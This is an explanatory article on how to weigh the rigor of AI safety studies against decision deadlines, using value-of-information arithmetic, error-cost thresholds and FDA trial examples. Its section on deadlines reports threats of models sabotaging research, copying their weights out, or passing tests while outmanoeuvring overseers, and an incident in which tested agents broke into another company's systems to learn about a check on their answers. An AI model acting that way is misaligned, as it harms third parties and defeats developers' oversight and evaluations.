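# How rigorous should a safety study be when a decision is due? Value of information, error costs and deadlines

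## What a study is worth to a decision

Before artificial intelligence (AI) developers train a model further, use it or release it, they run safety studies to find out whether it could cause serious harm. Funders and legislators use similar studies to choose which research to pay for and which laws to pass. These studies differ in rigor, meaning how low their error rates are. A study can miss a dangerous model or a real effect, or it can raise a false alarm about a safe model or an effect that does not exist. Lowering these error rates usually takes more time and money, because it requires more test cases, more expert hours or a second team to repeat the work.

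Decisions often have deadlines, so a study's timing affects how useful it is. A team that plans to release a model in three weeks may be able to get a rough answer before the release or a reliable one two months after it. The reliable study would do better in any scientific review, but if the release goes ahead on schedule, its result will come too late to inform that decision. To compare the two studies, the team has to ask how much each would improve the decision. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the expected improvement in a decision from learning a study's result before making it.

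### A worked example

A team maintains a filter that blocks harmful requests to a chatbot, and it suspects that a recent update broke the filter. The filter is in one of two states, faulty or sound, and the team can take one of two actions, keeping it or rebuilding it. Each action has a loss in each state, which is the amount it would cost if the filter were in that state. Rebuilding costs $20,000 in either state. Keeping the filter costs nothing if it is sound but leads to $100,000 of damage if it is faulty. The team also needs a prior, the probability it gives each state before any study, and it puts the chance of a fault at 30 percent.

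| Loss, in thousands of dollars | Filter faulty (30%) | Filter sound (70%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Rebuild it | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Rebuilding has the lower expected loss, so it is the team's default action, the one it will take if no further evidence comes. The default can be the less cautious option. If the prior were 10 percent, keeping the filter would have an expected loss of only 10, and the team would keep it.

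Now suppose an infallible inspector could tell the team beforehand whether the filter is faulty. With probability 0.3 the inspector finds a fault and the team rebuilds, at a loss of 20. With probability 0.7 the filter is sound and the team keeps it, at no loss. The expected loss falls from 20 to 6. The difference of 14 is the expected value of perfect information, and a team that cares only about expected cost should pay up to $14,000 for the inspector's visit.

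Real studies make errors. Suppose an audit misses 20 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of sound filters. It flags a fault with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. After a flag, the chance of a fault is 0.24/0.31, or about 77 percent, and the team rebuilds. After a clean result, the chance of a fault is 0.06/0.69, or about 9 percent, and the expected loss from keeping the filter is 8.7, compared with 20 for rebuilding. Over both results, the expected loss is 0.31 × 20 + 0.69 × 8.7 = 12.2. The audit's expected value of sample information is therefore 20 − 12.2 = 7.8.

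Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, applied the same method to the question of what further data would sharpen estimates of HIV prevalence in London. They write both quantities as reductions in expected loss. For a choice among a fixed list of actions, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) and of sample information (EVSI) are:

$$\text{EVPI} = \min_d E[L(d,\theta)] - E\big[\min_d L(d,\theta)\big]$$

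$$\text{EVSI} = \min_d E[L(d,\theta)] - E_y\big[\min_d E[L(d,\theta)\mid y]\big]$$

Here *d* is an action, *θ* the state, *L* the loss, *y* the study's result and *E* an average weighted by probability. In the first term, which is the same in both formulas, the decision-maker picks one action now and keeps it whatever the state is. In the second term, the decision-maker picks after learning the state itself (EVPI) or only the study's result (EVSI).

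The formulas also give the value of a more rigorous audit. If the team halves both of the audit's error rates, to 10 percent misses and 5 percent false alarms, the audit's worth rises from $7,800 to $10,900. Halving them again raises it to $12,450. The team should stop after the first round of improvement if the second would cost more than the $1,550 it adds. Jackson and colleagues similarly subtract the cost of collecting data from its expected benefit and choose the design and sample size with the largest difference.

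### Results that cannot change the action, and the ceiling on the rest

A cheaper spot check might catch only 40 percent of faults, with the same false alarm rate of 10 percent. A flag would raise the team's probability of a fault from 30 to 63 percent, and a clean result would lower it to 22 percent. Keeping the filter is the better action only when the chance of a fault is below 20 percent, so the team will rebuild it whatever the spot check finds. The spot check is informative, but it is worth nothing to this decision because neither result could change the action. It may still be worth something to a different decision, such as whether to hold back the next update.

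More data does not always help either. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, describes someone who must guess which of two equally likely states is true, scoring 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. A reading that is right three times in four raises the expected score from 1/2 to 3/4. A second, independent reading of the same quality does not raise it further, because if the two readings agree, the person makes the same guess as before, and if they disagree, the odds return to even and neither guess is better than the other.

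Perfect information would be worth $14,000 to this decision, so no study of the filter can be worth more, however good its design. This ceiling is a useful first check on a proposal because it depends only on the prior and the losses. The team can turn down an audit that costs $15,000 without knowing its error rates.

Jackson and colleagues also define a tighter upper limit on the value of a study that addresses only one of several unknowns, called the expected value of partial perfect information. Suppose the damage from a faulty filter depended on how many users would exploit the fault. A survey of users could then be worth no more than knowing that number exactly, which may be worth far less than knowing everything.

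### Where the method came from

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, of Harvard Business School, first set out these ideas in detail in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Raiffa described the book's origins in *The Early Statistical Years* (Fienberg, 2008). In the 1950s, his colleagues at Columbia University mostly wanted to infer the features of a population from a sample. Raiffa's typical problem was how much of a product to stock when demand is unknown, and he saw sampling as a way to choose the right amount. Schlaifer, a classical historian by training, had to teach statistics to business students. He read the standard works and concluded that they left out a businessman's main problem, how to decide under uncertainty.

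Their book represents the problem as a tree with four moves. The decision-maker chooses an experiment, chance determines the result, the decision-maker acts, and chance reveals the true state. One option at the first move is the "null experiment" of acting now without more evidence. To value an experiment before running it, the decision-maker must work out what they would believe and do after each possible result. Schlaifer called the distribution of these future beliefs "pre-posterior". The filter calculation above has this form, and the team can do it before anyone starts the audit.

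Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication measures information from probabilities alone. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the engineer Ronald Howard argued that such a measure cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to someone with a choice to make, because it leaves out the consequences.

### Good's theorem and Blackwell's theorem

It would be convenient to skip this arithmetic and simply prefer the better evidence. Two theorems seem at first to allow it.

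In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility for an agent who has coherent preferences and updates by Bayes' rule. The guarantee can fail if the evidence is not free or the agent does not meet both conditions. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) sets out the proof. An agent who makes the observation can choose a separate action for each possible result. The agent can also take the same action whatever the result, which is the only option without the observation, and so cannot do worse on average. The gain is zero when the same action is best after every result, as with the spot check.

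Long before Good's answer, John Maynard Keynes asked in 1921 whether, when two probabilities are equal, one ought to act on the one that rests on more knowledge. He found the question perplexing. Torsell identifies several forerunners of Good's proof, including an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hosiasson tied the value of evidence to choices such as whether a photographer should travel to a country town when pictures are possible only in fine weather. Good also acknowledged the influence of Raiffa and Schlaifer.

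Whereas Good's theorem compares a study with no study, the mathematician David Blackwell compared one study with another. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision maker can achieve with it any expected losses achievable with the other. Blackwell showed that this holds whenever the second experiment is a degraded version of the first, but could prove the converse only for problems with two states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with the general equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes and extended it to experiments with infinitely many.

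*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the modern form of Blackwell's theorem, which states that three conditions on a pair of experiments are equivalent. The first condition is that adding random noise to the first experiment can produce the second. The second is that someone with the first experiment can use every strategy available to someone with the second. The third is that every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior and any losses, values the first experiment at least as much as the second.

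The thorough filter audit, for example, can be degraded into the standard one. The thorough audit has 10 percent misses and 5 percent false alarms. Randomly changing 2 in every 17 of its flags to clean results, and 1 in every 17 of its original clean results to flags, raises those rates to 20 percent and 10 percent, the same as the standard audit's. Anyone with the thorough audit's result could therefore imitate the standard audit, so no prior or set of losses could make the standard audit the better one to have.

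Blackwell's theorem does not rank most pairs of studies. Suppose a third, stricter audit misses only 5 percent of faults but raises false alarms on 40 percent of sound filters. With the losses in the table, it is worth 7.2, slightly less than the standard audit's 7.8. If an undetected fault would cost $200,000 instead of $100,000, the stricter audit is worth 5.7 and the standard one only 1.8. Neither audit is a degraded version of the other, so the theorem does not rank them, and the team has to use its losses and its prior to choose between them.

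A study that looks more precise than another may not be better for every decision. *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems* (Renou and Venel, 2024) cites an example from the statistician Erich Lehmann, in which one instrument gives readings spread evenly within 1/3 of the true value and another gives readings spread evenly within 1/2 of it. The two are not comparable in Blackwell's sense, meaning that neither is at least as useful as the other for every decision.

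### What time changes

Neither theorem accounts for deadlines. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, states that the theorem on free evidence requires that the agent be able to postpone the final decision and make the observation at no cost. A deadline removes that option. Blackwell's theorem compares two results as though both were available when the decision-maker acts. The thorough audit dominates the standard one, but if it finishes a month after the team must decide about the filter, it is worth nothing to that decision. The team could wait for it, but a possibly faulty filter would then run for another month, and neither theorem counts the harm this delay could do.

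Renou and Venel extend the comparison to information that arrives at different times. In their introductory example, a decision-maker faces the same choice twice, and the two choices count equally. One source gives no information before the first choice and reveals the state completely before the second. The other gives a weak signal before the first choice, right 7 times in 12, and nothing afterwards. They show that the late source is better for every decision of this kind. This is because a decision-maker who tosses a coin for the first choice and follows the full answer for the second will match the state 3 times in 4 on average, compared with 7 in 12 for the early source.

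By the same arithmetic, the late source stays better for everyone as long as the second choice carries at least a sixth of the total weight. If the second choice carries some weight but less than a sixth, neither source is better for everyone, and which one to prefer depends on the decision's prior and losses. Renou and Venel also allow all the weight to fall on a single period, as in one decision with one deadline. If that period is the first, the perfect answer comes too late to be worth anything, and the weak reading is the better source even though it is right only slightly more often than a coin flip.

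## Finding the decision and its real deadline

A study's value depends on the decision it informs, so the first step is to write that decision down. The record should state who will decide, what their options are, which option is the default, when they must choose, and which result would lead to which option.

### A written record of the decision

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for such a record. It proposes a standard format for reporting evaluations, the tests that measure what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Its checklist, based on a review of 52 papers, includes "decision linkage". Under this item, evaluators state which concrete decisions the results inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as shipping the model or not, adding safeguards, redesigning it or monitoring it more closely. Nearby items cover the audience, the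 uses to avoid and the stage at which people will use the results.

A stage such as "before release" still needs a date. In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) propose a longer record with fields for the decision-maker, the alternatives, the deadline and a review date. Combining the two proposals gives something like the following for a company about to release a model. The company can run a quick test that finishes just before the release date, or a slow test that is more reliable but takes eight weeks longer.

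| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The executive who approves releases |
| Actions | Release the model, or hold it back |
| Default action | Release |
| Deadline | The planned release date, three weeks away |
| If the test flags a danger | Hold the model back |
| If the test finds nothing | Release |
| Results in time | Quick test yes, slow test no |

The two rows on results need the most care. If the executive would release the model even after a flag, then the test, like the spot check of the filter, has no value to this decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to settle which decisions depend on a test before they build it, and to ask whether the decision-maker will rely on the test alone. Often experts will weigh the result first, in which case the entry is only a forecast of what they will do. If they would overrule half of all flags at random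 and release anyway, the test loses half its value.

Naming the decision also shows how rigorous the study needs to be. Palia and colleagues point out that one verified case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to restrict access, even if nobody knows how often it happens. But choosing between two configurations of a product requires comparable measurements of both. For similar reasons, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, have organisations list their decision points, such as whether to go ahead with a pilot, before they choose any evaluation method.

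There is no evidence yet that such records improve decisions. Palia and colleagues call this an empirical question and warn that their record could become "compliance theater" if organisations reward people for completing it. Current reporting falls far short of either proposal. Across 635 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), the median had documentation for only 10.7 percent of the fields that Reuel and colleagues checked.

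### Why public release can be the wrong deadline

The deadline in the table is the release date, the date outsiders can see. Governments often work to it too. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that officials wanted to understand the security implications before the models reached the market. However, a company's own staff may have used a model for months before its release.

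In January 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It argues that a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Employees could misuse it. The model itself could pursue goals its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars because the main risk is to the customer, but a test just before an AI model's release comes too late to prevent these harms. METR still thought pre-release tests were probably necessary, since they can prevent harm by outside users, but it asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

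In early 2025 this was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their safety. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, as saying soon afterwards: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Hobbhahn reasoned that a capable model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or internal testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here, because it was working to become the kind of embedded evaluator it recommends, but the timing of the breach supports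 its point.

Several earlier decisions can therefore set the deadline for a safety study:

| Decision | Harm that can begin there | What stopping later would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue training | Theft of the weights, misbehaviour during training | The weights still exist and thieves can still take them |
| First internal use | Misuse by staff, sabotage by the model | Any damage already done |
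| Use in AI research | Flaws passed on to the next model | The successor that the model helped to build |
| Public release | Misuse by outside users | Any damage already done, and any copies that users hold |

The internal dates can fall long before the public one. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, partly because automating their own research would increase their lead over competitors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report from April 2026, gives 24 February as the start of internal use, after a 24-hour review that the company had introduced for this model. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the model was still not public four months later. An eight-week test that began on 24 February would have produced results on 21 April, well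 before a general release but eight weeks after internal use began.

The gap varies widely between models. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months, but companies later released most models fairly soon after training and testing. "First internal use" also needs a definition. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* reproduces a METR chart that dates each internal Anthropic model from when most employees could use it, although a small group of testers had access to Mythos before that.

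AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the most important decision is whether to use a model for AI research. A model that automates this research helps shape its successor's goals. If those goals are bad, the successor may still pass its safety tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back, so testing it before release may be too late. The group also argues that delaying only public release can do harm, because it widens the gap between what companies have and what everyone else can study or prepare for.

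This argument concerns AI takeover and extreme concentration of power. For other harms, the release date can still be the right deadline, and AI Futures Project accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse by outsiders in the short term. Release can also be a legal deadline. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model to the public, so evidence for that report has to arrive by then. But Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that most use "deploy" in a way that could cover more than public release.

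Choosing the earliest possible deadline also has drawbacks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum test period before internal use but would let training continue during that period. One reason is that a rule blocking further training would encourage developers to set aside fewer versions for testing.

The company in the example can now check its record. If it is worried that customers will get help with weapons, the release date is still the right deadline. If it is worried that the model will sabotage its research, and staff already use the model, the deadline for first internal use has passed. The company must still decide whether to continue that use, and it can revisit that decision at any time, so a one-off test before release is a poor fit. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment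 of how developers use models internally, with detailed reports at least every quarter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took a similar approach, assessing the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a four-week window.

### Fixed, movable and unknown deadlines

Once the company has identified the right decision, it should record whether the deadline is fixed or movable. A deadline is fixed if the people planning the study cannot change it, as with a vote in a legislature or the closing date of a grant round. It is movable if they can change it by accepting the consequences of delay. If the company records a movable deadline as fixed, it rules out the slow test without considering what would happen if it took eight more weeks. The same date can be movable for one party and fixed for another. For example, a company can postpone its own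 release, but an outside tester who depends on the company's voluntary access usually cannot.

Some decisions have deadlines that nobody knows in advance. A rival's launch may force a company to decide, or a legislature may lose interest in a bill. Stix and colleagues warned in April 2025 that the window for policy on internal use might close soon, but could not give a date. In such cases, the study's value should be multiplied by the probability that the decision will still be open when the results arrive.

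If *V* is what the study would be worth in time, *t* the months until it reports and *T* the unknown month in which the decision closes, its value is *V* × P(*T* > *t*). The simplest assumption is that an open decision has the same chance of closing in every month. With a median deadline of *m* months, the probability halves every *m* months:

$$P(T>t)=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/m}$$

If the median deadline is 12 months, the decision has about a 5.6 percent chance of closing each month. A study that takes one month keeps 94 percent of its value, and one that takes nine months keeps 59 percent. The longer study is therefore the better choice only if it would be worth at least about 1.6 times as much as the shorter one when both arrive on time. If the median deadline is only three months, the studies keep 79 and 12.5 percent of their value, and the longer one must be worth more than six times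 as much.

This can reverse the ranking of the two filter audits. The standard audit was worth $7,800, and the one with half its error rates was worth $10,900. If the first takes one month, the second takes nine and the median deadline is 12 months, their values fall to about $7,400 and $6,500. The more accurate audit is then worth less, even before the team subtracts its extra cost or any damage from a faulty filter in the meantime.

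A constant monthly chance is a convenient assumption, but it can be badly wrong because it implies that a decision still open after a year is no closer to closing than it was at the start. Suppose instead that the team is sure the decision will close between months 6 and 18, with every date equally likely. The median is still 12 months, but the one-month study now keeps all its value and the nine-month study keeps 75 percent. The team should use the probabilities it believes and allow for overruns. Under the constant-chance assumption, a study equally likely to take 9 or 15 months keeps about 51 percent of its value.

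*V* should also be the study's value in the cases where the decision is still open. For example, if a legislature would act early only after a serious accident, good evidence may matter most in those early decisions. An average over all cases would then overstate the value of a slow study.

### What a late result can still do

A result that misses the deadline may still help in other ways. People who favour a slow study often cite these benefits in general terms. The record should list each benefit separately, with an estimate of its value.

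The most direct benefit of a late test is that it can reverse the decision to release a model. Suppose the test has a 10 percent chance of exposing a real danger, the company would withdraw the model in four out of five such cases, and a withdrawal would save $2 million on balance. The test is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $2 million, or $160,000, less the expected cost of false alarms. This estimate depends heavily on whether the company would act, so the record should include who can order a withdrawal and on what evidence. It also depends on how much harm can still be prevented. According to notes from a visit to Congress by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quoted in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the company's "rogue model" has been permanently deactivated. Deactivation prevents further harm from the model but cannot undo a break-in that has already happened.

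A late result can also inform the next decision of the same kind. Suppose a second team will face the same choice about its own copy of the filter, with the same prior and losses. There is an even chance that the two copies are alike enough for the first team's audit to apply, and engineers can tell whether they are. The late audit is then worth half of $7,800, or $3,900, to the second team. Palia and colleagues warn against assuming that results carry over, and want evaluators to list what has changed between the two systems and explain why the old result should still hold.

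Developers do reuse results in this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based part of its case on an earlier, more capable model, Claude Fable 5. The company had judged that model to pose very low alignment risk, the risk of harm from a model acting on unintended goals. Reusing a result can also carry over its errors. In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Those disclosures came too late to inform the earlier releases.

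*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes settings, has teams record each round of testing and the decision that followed, even when the round ends without a release. A team can then reuse earlier results and see whether colleagues have already tried and abandoned a similar configuration.

General knowledge is the hardest benefit to value. After the Hugging Face breach, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises their finding that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their answers, which OpenAI never ran. The investigation came too late to prevent the breach, but it may help developers design future tests and decide how closely to watch them. A proposal for a late study should name at least one such decision, who will make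 it and what they might do differently. If nobody can name one, the study may still be good science, but its estimated value for decisions should include nothing for general knowledge.

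## Pricing the two kinds of error

The company in the running example must release its model or hold it back. Before it can compare the quick test with the slow one, it needs a prior probability that the model is dangerous and a cost for each kind of error. Suppose its staff put that probability at 3 percent. Releasing a dangerous model would cost 100. Holding back a safe one would cost 5, in lost revenue and in benefits that users go without. Correct actions cost nothing. The unit could be millions of dollars, but for a given probability, the choice of action depends only on the ratio of the two costs, 20 to 1.

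| Loss | Model dangerous (3%) | Model safe (97%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 0 | 3 |
| Hold back | 0 | 5 | 4.85 |

Releasing has the lower expected loss, so it is the default action. If the probability of danger were *p*, releasing would have an expected loss of 100*p* and holding back one of 5(1 − *p*). The two are equal at the decision threshold, the probability of danger at which holding a model back becomes better than releasing it. With *M* for the cost of releasing a dangerous model and *F* for the cost of holding back a safe one:

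$$p^*=\frac{F}{M+F}=\frac{5}{105}\approx 4.8\%$$

The company can find its default without exact values for *M* and *F*. With a 3 percent prior, releasing is better as long as *M* is less than 97/3, or about 32, times *F*. The company can also work backwards from a decision to the ratio it implies. An executive who would release a model with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous is treating a dangerous release as at most nine times as bad as a needless delay, and colleagues can ask whether the executive believes that.

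### How strong a result has to be

A test can stop this release only if a flag raises the probability of danger from 3 percent to more than 4.8 percent. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. The prior odds are 3/97 and the threshold odds are 5/100. A result multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. A flag therefore changes the decision only if

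$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{5}{100}\times\frac{97}{3}\approx 1.62$$

The same number is the ratio of the two expected losses in the table, 4.85 to 3.

A test that is right 60 percent of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe, is worth nothing to this decision. Its flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and raises the probability of danger to 4.4 percent, at which the company would still release the model. A test that is equally accurate on dangerous and safe models has to be right about 62 percent of the time to change the decision.

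Whether a test is good enough depends on how often it flags safe models as well as how often it catches dangerous ones. A test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models but also flags 60 percent of safe ones has the same likelihood ratio of 1.5 and is just as useless here. A test that catches only 10 percent of dangerous models but flags 2 percent of safe ones has a ratio of 5. A flag from that test raises the probability of danger to 13 percent, and the company should hold the model back.

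If releasing a dangerous model would instead cause a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to 5/1,005, or about 0.5 percent, and the expected loss from releasing rises to 30. Holding back becomes the default, so the test can change the decision only by clearing the model. A clean result justifies release only if its likelihood ratio is below 4.85/30, or about 0.16, which means that a safe model must be at least six times as likely as a dangerous one to produce a clean result.

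A test that is right 80 percent of the time meets the first requirement but not the second. When a dangerous release costs 100, a flag from the test raises the probability of danger to 11 percent, which is enough to stop the release. When the cost is 1,000, a clean result lowers the probability to 0.77 percent, which is still above the threshold, so the company holds the model back whatever the test finds. Raising the cost of an error can therefore make a noisy test useless. The table shows the range of costs over which a test of each quality could change the decision, with the same prior and cost of 5 for holding back a safe model.

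| How often the test is right, in either state | Cost of a dangerous release at which it can matter |
|---|---|
| 60% | 108 to 243 |
| 80% | 40 to 647 |
| 95% | 8.5 to 3,072 |

All three ranges include 162, the cost at which releasing and holding back have the same expected loss. Even weak evidence can change the decision when the cost is near 162, but only a rigorous study can change it when the cost is much higher or lower.

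### Why a fixed significance level is a poor substitute

Many researchers skip this calculation and use a fixed significance level, usually 5 percent. They count an effect as real if, were there no effect, a result at least as extreme as theirs would turn up no more than 5 percent of the time. In a test for danger, this means setting the cutoff so that the test flags 5 percent of safe models as dangerous.

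The significance level is close to the 4.8 percent threshold only by coincidence. The significance level is the probability that the test flags a model if the model is safe, whereas the threshold is a probability that the model is dangerous, given all the evidence. The significance level does not reflect the prior, the cost of either error or how many dangerous models the test misses.

Following the 5 percent standard can lead to mistakes after either a clean result or a flag. Suppose a test at the 5 percent level catches 60 percent of dangerous models, and a dangerous release costs 1,000. After a clean result the probability of danger is 1.3 percent, so releasing has an expected loss of about 13 and holding back one of about 5. A company that releases whenever a test finds nothing significant would still release the model. Now suppose a dangerous release costs the original 100 and the company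 uses the 80 percent test. That test flags 20 percent of safe models, so its flags do not meet the 5 percent standard. The company should still hold back a flagged model, because an 11 percent chance of danger is more than twice the threshold.

### Error rates fitted to the disease

The most detailed attempt to replace a fixed significance level with one based on the harm each kind of error does comes from medicine. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) describes the usual practice of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as requiring two trials that are each significant at the 5 percent level. Because the tests are generally two-sided, an ineffective drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work in a given trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked which rate would do patients the least harm.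 They point out that medicine took its conventional error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has very different consequences from rejecting a good drug.

A drug trial looks for a benefit, so a false alarm puts a useless drug on the market and a miss keeps a good one off it. The AI company's safety study looks for harm, so a false alarm keeps a safe model off the market. A looser standard for flagging an effect therefore leads to more drug approvals but fewer model releases.

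Montazerhodjat and Lo model a trial with *n* patients taking the drug and *n* taking a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either does nothing except cause side effects or improves the outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation. With *α* for the false alarm rate and *β* for the miss rate, the expected cost of the trial and the decision that follows it is:

$$p_0\,(N c_1\alpha + n c_1) + p_1\,(N c_2\beta + \gamma n N c_2)$$

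Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the prior probabilities that the drug is useless and that it is effective, both set at 50 percent, and *N* is the number of people with the disease. The cost per person of taking a useless drug, *c*₁, is 0.07 for every disease, an estimate based on the harm that medical treatment does in the United States. The cost per person of going without an effective drug, *c*₂, is the severity of the disease, which is the sum of deaths and years lived with disability, divided by the number of people who have the disease or died of it.

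The two terms containing *n* measure the harm done by the trial itself. If the drug is useless, the patients taking it suffer its side effects. If it is effective, every extra patient delays it for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo set *γ* at 0.00004, so each additional patient per arm adds 0.004 percent of the harm of rejecting an effective drug. They then find the sample size and approval cutoff that together minimise the total harm.

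| Disease | Severity | Patients per arm | Optimal false alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

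In this model, the conventional 2.5 percent significance level is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for diabetes and prostate cancer. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the published version of the analysis, gives optimal levels of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The difference comes from the error costs in the threshold formula. With these costs, a regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug once the probability that it works exceeds 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or 9 percent, and a prostate cancer drug once that probability exceeds 58 percent.

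A conventional trial with a 2.5 percent false alarm rate and a 10 percent miss rate needs 1,345 patients per arm. The optimal trial for pancreatic cancer is smaller and quicker, and it misses far fewer effective drugs, because it tolerates many more false alarms. For the milder diseases, the optimal trial is larger than the conventional one and has lower rates of both errors.

These figures depend heavily on the inputs. If the prior probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60 percent instead of 50, the optimal false alarm rate rises to 51.2 percent, and by Montazerhodjat and Lo's equations the optimal trial shrinks to about 690 patients per arm. The model also overstates the harm of a wrongful rejection, because it counts the whole burden of the disease although a drug with so modest an effect would remove only part of it. This pushes the optimal false alarm rates up, most of all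 for severe diseases. The general pattern that the false alarm rate should rise with the severity of the disease is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Regulators already move some way in this direction. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the FDA can accept a higher risk that a drug is ineffective when patients have few other options, but deciding case by case makes its decisions hard to defend. In January 2026, the agency issued a nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains that a trial could count as a success if the probability of a clinically meaningful benefit exceeds a stated level. Companies could set that level to keep the usual error rates or, if the FDA agrees, base it on other measures, such as the probability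 of a correct decision.

### Who should set the threshold

Someone has to supply the costs in these calculations, and philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether it should be the scientists. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
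3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner's examples came from quality control. Suppose that, judging from samples, a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of roller-skate ball bearings are equally likely to be free of faults. An inspector might pass the bearings and reject the vaccine, because a mistake about the vaccine would be far worse.

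Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denies the first premise. The hypothesis that the vaccine is free of live virus does not specify how the vaccine will be used. A doctor might want to inoculate children and a vet pet monkeys, and the same evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone does not help, because it would be too strict for the vet. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should report the probability that the hypothesis is true and leave the doctor and the vet to apply their own thresholds.

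The reply applies well to the running example. Calling the model "safe" would hide disagreement over how much risk is acceptable. If evaluators instead report a 2 percent chance that it is dangerous, a company with a 4.8 percent threshold can release it, while a reader with a 0.5 percent threshold can object.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answers that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others, but he considers this one of the most serious problems for his view. He also concedes that the view does not resemble ordinary science. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws and attach no probabilities to them.

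### Choices inside a study

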